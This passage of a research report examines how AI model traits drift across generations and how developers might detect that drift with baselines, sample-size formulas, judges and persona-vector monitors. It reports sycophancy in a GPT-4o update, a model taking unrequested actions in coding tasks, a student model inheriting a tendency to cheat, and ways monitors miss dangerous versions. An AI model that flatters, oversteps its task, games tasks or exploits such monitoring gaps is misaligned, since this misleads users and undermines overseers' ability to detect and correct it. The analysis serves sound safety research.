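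OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no runs that isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. Still, little in the account suggests copying between generations. The company says it makes each update by fine-tuning a pre-trained base model on example replies and then applying reinforcement learning, which resembles starting over more than continuing from the previous version. Restoring the previous version solved the problem because that version was more balanced, so the update can't have copied the excess from it.

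The change is better described as one strong round of selection with a new selector. It could have become drift across generations if OpenAI had later trained another model on the flattering replies, or on users' ratings of them, but nothing in the post-mortem suggests this. The flattery became conspicuous within a weekend of a single update, much faster than the goblins, which took several releases and a change of personality settings.

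Both changes got past OpenAI's checks, for different reasons. None of the tests the company used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The results of its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them. It has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to add tests for sycophancy.

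### What developers disclose about model-written training data

In the same post-mortem, OpenAI says that its supervised fine-tuning uses a broad set of ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". According to the goblin report, replies from reinforcement learning can also be reused as supervised fine-tuning data. The two documents confirm that at least one large company trains models on earlier models' text, as the experiments did. Neither gives the proportion of model-written text, names the models that wrote it or describes the filters in detail, and a forecast of drift would need all three.

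According to *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, developers commonly run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the answers or reasoning that succeeded, and mix them into the training data of later models. Forethought thinks almost all current language models probably train on some synthetic data, though companies have not confirmed this for each model.

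Pillay (2026), in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities*, reports that developers of several Chinese models trained them partly on the outputs of another company's model, Anthropic's Claude. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi 2.5, several users asked it who it was and it replied, "I am Claude." Kimi could have learned that reply from conversations posted online, so the reply alone doesn't prove deliberate training on Claude's outputs. Either way, a trait that seems to come from a model's predecessor may have come from a competitor's model.

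### Traits from one release to the next

Developers sometimes report how a new model's manner differs from that of earlier ones. Pillay quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, as "less emotive and less positive than other recent Claude models". The model also showed fewer "spiritual behaviors", which Anthropic defines as unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. These behaviors are close to the bliss trait that Roe and colleagues planted in small models. The decline shows that such language doesn't always increase from one commercial model to the next. Anthropic may have trained against the trait or changed something else that reduced it, so it didn't necessarily fade by itself.

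Pillay also describes two Google models in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which models from several companies work on weekly challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its computer was full of bugs, quit a chess tournament and wrote gloomily about the other models. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was similarly suspicious, but Shoshannah Tekofsky, who helps run the experiment, says the older model tended to give up while the newer one tried to work out what to do. Observers also noticed military terms such as "missions" and "operations" in the newer model's notes.

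The resemblance could be inherited through training data. It could also arise because both models came from the same company, or because they worked in the same setting, where other participants had started to accept the older model's claims about bugs. An effect of the setting would be drift within conversations, not between generations. The case is a good reason to run a test, but it is poor evidence of what the test would find because it involves so few models and no fixed set of prompts.

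OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the absolute rates remained low. This tendency matters more than a preference for a particular word, but the comparison covers only two releases and doesn't identify a cause.

### Many causes for one change

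If the training loop amplified a trait, that trait would increase between releases, but many other changes could also increase it. The company may have used a new base model, new human examples, a different reward or revised guidelines, or it may have changed the system prompt without training anything. As the GPT-4o update shows, changes that look harmless separately can also alter a model's manner when combined.

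How often ChatGPT mentions goblins also depends on which personalities its users choose. At the time of OpenAI's analysis, the Nerdy personality produced two thirds of all goblin mentions. If its users had all switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the average rate for those, ChatGPT's overall rate would have fallen by about 66% with no change to the weights. If Nerdy's share of replies had instead doubled to 5%, the overall rate would have risen by about 66%. OpenAI attributes the actual drop in GPT-5.4 to the retirement of the Nerdy personality.

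The same model name can refer to different versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a 6 August update to the system card, distinguishes July and August versions of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The August versions went into ordinary chats, while the July versions stayed in Codex and another product. Users who compared "GPT-5.6" in two places might therefore have been comparing different models. OpenAI also warns in the original card that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A trend built from successive cards could therefore include changes in the older models' scores.

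Outsiders can remove some of these problems by saving replies to the same prompts from each dated version, under the same system prompt. They would then know that the model itself had changed. To attribute the change to training on the predecessor's outputs, they would still need to compare two successors that differ only in whether their training data included those outputs, and only the developer can train those.

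### Why behaviour may stick

Traits that stay the same over many releases also have several explanations. Forethought argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence much more capable ones. Companies write that behaviour down in model specs, which they present as provisional. OpenAI's is meant to apply only zero to three months ahead. Forethought worries that rules written for limited systems will persist in systems they don't suit, and that people will stop noticing that anyone chose them.

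It describes four kinds of inertia. Direct inertia comes from the training loop itself. Institutional inertia comes from the company, where many teams must agree on a new spec. The new spec may also fail in unknown ways, while the old one's failures are already known. The third kind arises because users get used to a model's manner and outside developers build software that relies on its refusals. OpenAI found GPT-4o hard to withdraw partly for this reason. Finally, once the public expects a behaviour such as political impartiality, a company that drops it will attract attention.

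Only direct inertia involves one model learning from another. Forethought argues that this can pass on more than skill, even though companies keep synthetic answers because they are correct. It cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, discarded every case in which it cheated, and trained a student on the remaining reasoning with the instruction removed. The student still acquired a tendency to cheat, plausibly because the first model had considered cheating in its reasoning even when its answer was honest.

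Forethought also makes a broader argument, based on the idea that a model learns what kind of character would write its training text. A person can get a good sense of an author from the author's collected works, and a successor may train on far more of its predecessor's writing than any biographer could read. A new model may also read descriptions of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" in public discussion online and act accordingly, though Forethought accepts that later training might largely remove the effect of these descriptions.

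Forethought tentatively suggests that abstract or global attitudes could be much harder to change quickly between generations than specific inherited habits. A developer can counter a well-defined, easily noticed behaviour by writing training examples that go against it. Forethought offers no experiment comparing habits with attitudes.

The goblin case supports the claim that a specific habit is simple to train away, but only after someone has noticed it and traced its cause, and by then the next release may be under way. Once OpenAI knew the cause, it had an obvious reward to remove and a list of words to filter. But the habit had been visible since November, and one more model acquired it because the company had begun training that model before it found the cause.

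Broad attitudes can evidently change quickly. A single update greatly increased flattery, a fairly broad trait, in GPT-4o, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues shifted a model's general readiness to refuse with just 20 prompts. Both changes were accidental, though, and were for the worse by the standards of OpenAI or the researchers' safety tests. Deliberately changing an attitude in a chosen way without disturbing others is a different task, and OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery by going back to the old weights rather than by training it out.

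Forethought recommends that companies prepare for such changes early, for example by writing alternative specs, building matching training data and tests, and trying them on smaller internal models. It also advises particular care when models gain a new ability or role, such as negotiating with people other than their users, because the first habit to form there may last.

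## How far drift can go before anyone notices

A developer looks for drift by asking an old model and a new one the same questions and comparing their scores. How much drift the test misses depends on which old model the developer picks, how many replies each model gives, which grader scores them, and whether the questions touch the trait that drifted.

### Comparing with the first model

Suppose that flattery, scored out of 100, rises by 4 points in each generation, and that an alarm goes off at a rise of 15 points. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor sees a rise of only 4 points each time, so the alarm has not gone off even after ten generations, when flattery is 40 points above its starting level. A developer who compares each model with the first one sees a rise of 12 points after three generations and 16 after four, which sets off the alarm.

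Random error also makes small changes hard to detect. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point rise, it has only a 29% chance of detecting the 4-point rise between neighbouring generations. When each generation is compared with the first model instead, the same test has an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the second generation and about a 99% chance in the third.

A fixed baseline also flags every change the developer wanted. If the company has deliberately made replies shorter, the length alarm will go off in every later generation. The company may adopt its latest approved model as the new baseline, but after each reset, up to 15 points of earlier drift in every other trait are no longer counted. It is safer to reset the baseline only for the trait the company meant to change.

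Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, build a fixed baseline into a monitoring system. Their index compares a model's current answer with its first answer to the same task:

drift index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term ranges from 0 (no change) to 1, and "distribution" compares a set of recent answers with the original ones. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 over up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness.

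We can learn little about training from this result, because the model's weights never changed. In each cycle, Qwen3-8B revised its previous answer in response to a prompt based on an assessment of that answer. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number of tasks used to set the thresholds (6 and 18). The choice of baseline is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish that the alarm works.

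The formula also shows how a single overall score can hide a large change in one trait. If only a model's vocabulary changed, the index could not exceed 0.12, however extreme the change. Kaplan found the same problem after fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run of a self-interest test, the share of answers in which the model declined extra resources or influence fell by about 18 points. The average over all seven dimensions tested fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. When Kaplan repeated the self-interest test with new questions, the share fell by 12 points.

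### How many replies a test needs

Kaplan's main tests used 30 questions per trait, each in six wordings. The smallest shift they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the trait and on how much the model's answers varied. Kaplan also sampled each model twice to measure how much scores move when the model hasn't changed. A model's two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, so a rise of 4 points between two generations would barely stand out from this variation. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

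Rare habits need far larger samples. For a habit that appears in a share p₁ of the old model's replies and p₂ of the new model's, the number of replies needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For illustration, if a habit starts in one reply out of 10,000 and becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did after the launch of GPT-5.1, the developer needs about 96,000 replies from each model. The habit would appear in about 10 of the old model's replies and 26 of the new one's. With 1,000 replies from each, there is a 69% chance that the habit appears in none of them.

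The formula assumes that the replies are independent. In Kaplan's data, answers to different wordings of the same question were similar, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At three times the variance, the number of replies needed rises from 96,000 to nearly 290,000.

A chatbot service that gives ten million replies a day produces a sample of this size, 96,000 replies, in about 14 minutes of ordinary use, and the questions are far more varied than any test writer would think of. But a user who reads 50 replies a day would see the habit only about once in 200 days before the rise and once in 73 days after it. Users notice such habits because the habits occur in clusters, as the goblins did under one personality setting, and because people compare notes online.

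Clustering also reduces the number of replies needed to check a suspected habit. If the habit is a hundred times as common in one setting and rises by the same proportion, about 940 replies from each model are enough. But someone must first suspect the habit and find the setting. Both models should answer the same saved sample of real prompts, because raw counts from real traffic also shift with users' settings.

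### A judge that drifts too

A program can count mentions of goblins, but measuring flattery or gloom requires a judge. Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it scores, as long as the same judge is used throughout. If it scores every reply 10 points too low, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one model's score from the other's. The judge may still be unable to detect some changes. In Kaplan's tests, the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

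The errors no longer cancel if the judge changes between tests. Suppose a developer always uses the newest model as the judge, and each model scores flattery relative to its own level. If flattery rises by 4 points a generation, so does the judge's standard, and the score never changes. If the standard rises by only 2 points, the alarm goes off in the eighth generation instead of the fourth.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence that a lineage of models can share a judge's preferences. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 write replies to 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each model's replies. The three models then judged the students against one another. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the win rate under a student's own teacher was 23.6% higher than its average win rate under the two teachers. At that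 rate, a student that won half its comparisons on average would win about 62% when judged by its own teacher and 38% when judged by the other.

The team then added a generation by training a new Mistral model on the first student's replies. The excess was still 19.3% when the replies answered the original prompts and 22.3% when they answered different ones, so whatever produced the judge's preference had survived two rounds of training almost undiminished. But the effect depends heavily on the pair of models, and between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero.

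Hiding the author's name does not solve the problem, as Ansari and colleagues also found. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the judges recognised their own students' replies no better than chance. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written a reply was right 82.4% of the time, so the students did have distinct styles. The judges apparently responded to these styles without being able to identify them.

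Other comparisons mostly show the same pattern. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges in several languages with human labels and six unrelated judges, and found that most favoured related models. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.78% lower than the other judges did. A developer therefore can't correct for family bias by subtracting a standard amount.

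An unrelated judge reduces this risk, but it has to remain available. Li and colleagues had to replace Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because the older version was no longer available. A developer can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight judge. Kaplan also advises keeping every reply so that a new judge can rescore the whole lineage.

Human judges are not part of the lineage, but they cost more and often disagree. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the two annotators whose labels the team kept gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Human judges are probably most useful for checking a sample of the fixed judge's scores, especially for traits it might not detect.

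Researchers can also run a fixed scorer on the training text. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, used the same outside classifier to score language models' answers and training data on five standard personality traits. Scoring a predecessor's replies this way before the successor trains on them could reveal a trait that is visible in the text.

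### Traits and settings that nobody tests

Even a perfect judge scores only the traits on its list. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits models on 53 traits, with 40 prompts for each, but any such list reflects what its writers thought might matter.

*VibeCheck* (2024) starts from the replies instead of a list. A language model reads two models' answers to the same questions and names the ways they differ. It treats each difference as a scale, describing what counts as high or low on it. A program groups similar scales and another model removes near-duplicates, leaving fewer than 20. The method then scores both models' answers on these scales. It resembles the comparison Pope and his co-authors proposed in 2023, except that a model names the differences directly.

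Such a search could find a new tendency toward short, dramatic sentences that no one thought to measure. It would probably miss a rare habit. If the comparing model reads 200 of the new model's replies, it has about a 5% chance of seeing the habit from the earlier example, even after that habit has become more common. Testing 20 scales at the 5% level also produces one false alarm on average, so the developer should confirm any difference on fresh replies. A comparing model from the same lineage may also treat a habit it shares with the new model as normal and not report it.

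Tests can also miss a trait they check for if they use the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the Qwen model on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. The copy trained on three-quarters harmful answers scored only 1.2 points worse on self-interest than a copy trained on correct advice when it reasoned before answering, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same copy scored 30 points worse. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the difference.

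Kaplan offers several explanations, including the possibility that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. Whatever the cause, a company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money may expose drift it never measured. The system prompt can also hide a trait, as the silent owl preference showed. Even testing three system prompts in five languages, with reasoning on and off, requires running the whole test 30 times.

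### Persona vectors

A trait that doesn't show in a model's replies may still show in its activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for tracking traits and screening training data. To build one, a developer prompts a model to display a trait, then to avoid it, and takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

The vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality, and adding or subtracting a vector made the trait stronger or weaker (summarised in *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). A developer can score each new model along the vector, as with the owl probe, and can screen training data for replies whose activations point strongly in its direction.

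Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether such measurements could replace most behavioural tests during training. Every ten training steps, they used 115 neutral prompts to record the positions of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along seven directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. A program calibrated on earlier runs predicted whether more than 6% of a model's answers would be misaligned. The table compares its performance with that of simpler signals on 468 saved versions of the models, 217 of them dangerous.

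| Signal | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms among safe versions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Developers can measure the total size of the change without a list of traits, so it could prompt a search for traits that nobody had named. However, this measure missed about a quarter of the dangerous versions. Kaplan's readings also suggest caution. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on correct medical advice moved it along the power-seeking direction without making its behaviour worse, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. A large shift shows that training changed the model, but the developer needs a comparable harmless run to tell whether the change matters.

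The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold four times, at the same check 16 times, and afterwards four times. Its advantage is that it takes so little compute that it can be run often.

The monitor is less well suited to a long lineage. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on a clean starting model, it failed on models that were already misaligned, and recalibrating did not make it reliable. With carry-over, each generation starts where its predecessor ended, so the monitor may work worst when drift has gone furthest. It can also fail on a new base model. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version before recalibration and 16.4% of them afterwards. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors change during pretraining before they stabilise,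 so a vector from one base model may not measure the same trait in another.

Outsiders can't use these methods on closed models because they have no access to the activations. The choice of directions also matters. When the monitor used seven directions for style, such as warmth, formality and humour, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous versions. A monitor that works well for one part of a model's character may therefore work poorly for another.

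### What the remedies stop, and what they cost

Restarting from the base model removes the changes built up in the weights, but the new model can still learn drifted traits from the training text. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the second Mistral student was a fresh model, yet it still had most of the style the judge favoured. A restart also means teaching the model its useful improvements again.

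Mixing in fixed human-written text and filtering out a known habit both work against selection, much as restarting from a base model without the habit does. Suppose replies with a rare habit are R times as likely as others to pass the selection step. The habit then becomes rarer only if human text without it makes up more than 1 − 1/R of the training set, or if a filter removes more than that share of the replies with it. This threshold is one third at R = 1.5 and two thirds at R = 3.

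Human text counteracts any habit it lacks, including habits no one has noticed. But buying enough to make up a third of a training set is expensive, and the lineage will also drift towards any leanings in that text. A smaller share still helps somewhat. Li and colleagues found that the judges' bias rose with the share of model-written text in the students' training data, with no clear threshold below which the bias vanished.

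A word filter takes almost no compute and can easily catch more than two thirds of the goblin mentions. But it catches only the words on its list, and it may delete useful text, such as a legitimate question about frogs. Filtering out gloomy text requires a judge, and the filter will miss whatever the judge misses. Neither filter can stop a trait that passes through data unrelated to it.

Neutral selection means choosing replies for their content without favouring any manner of writing. A developer can try to achieve this by rewriting the candidates in a uniform style before the judge sees them. When Li and colleagues did this for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the bias fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. On a separate set of replies with human verdicts, however, paraphrasing left a judge's errors about as lopsided as they were (18.7 on the team's measure, against 17.8 before). Correcting the judge's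 scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the figure to 7.3. Selection can become more neutral, but none of these methods made it fully neutral. The developer also gives up some control over tone, which is often a reason for using preference training. Neutral selection does not remove the random walk or the pull of the base model.

Keeping old models lets the developer compare new models with the first and go back to an earlier one, but it doesn't stop drift. Storage costs little compared with training, but the developer must also keep the system prompt, sampling settings and judge. Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the old and new models should run on the same server. Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving a version at every cycle and having people review the record every 10 to 20 cycles. A lineage that drifts by 4 points a generation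 would change by 40 to 80 points between reviews.

### Early, late or not at all

The table gives a rough judgement of what a careful developer would notice if they kept the first model, used a fixed outside judge and tested each trait with several dozen questions.

| Kind of drift | When the developer would probably notice |
|---|---|
| A listed trait grows by several points a generation | Early, within two to four generations |
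| A trait grows until the replies lose coherence | Early, because the text itself looks broken |
| A common, unlisted change in manner | Early with an open-ended comparison, otherwise when users complain |
| A rare verbal habit | Late, usually through real traffic |
| Refusals weaken while ability scores stay intact | Early if the tests include harmful requests, otherwise after misuse |
| A trait shows only under an untested prompt or setting | When someone uses that setting, or never |
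| A trait lies in the judge's blind spot | Possibly never |

Changing one of the assumptions can move a trait down the table. If each model is compared only with its predecessor, a steady rise of 4 points could go unnoticed indefinitely. Even a large rise could look like no change if the newest model is the judge.

For a single trait, a developer can state how much drift a test might have missed. Kaplan could say with reasonable confidence that the Qwen model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice scored within 3 points of its comparison model on self-interest. But this limit applied only with reasoning turned on, and it did not cover traits outside the test.

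Sahoo and colleagues derive a more general limit on how fast drift can grow, but assume that drift in any cycle is at most a fixed multiple of the change in answer quality. A model could break that assumption if it started mentioning goblins in every reply while its answers stayed just as correct. No general bound is known on how far a model's character can drift before anyone notices.
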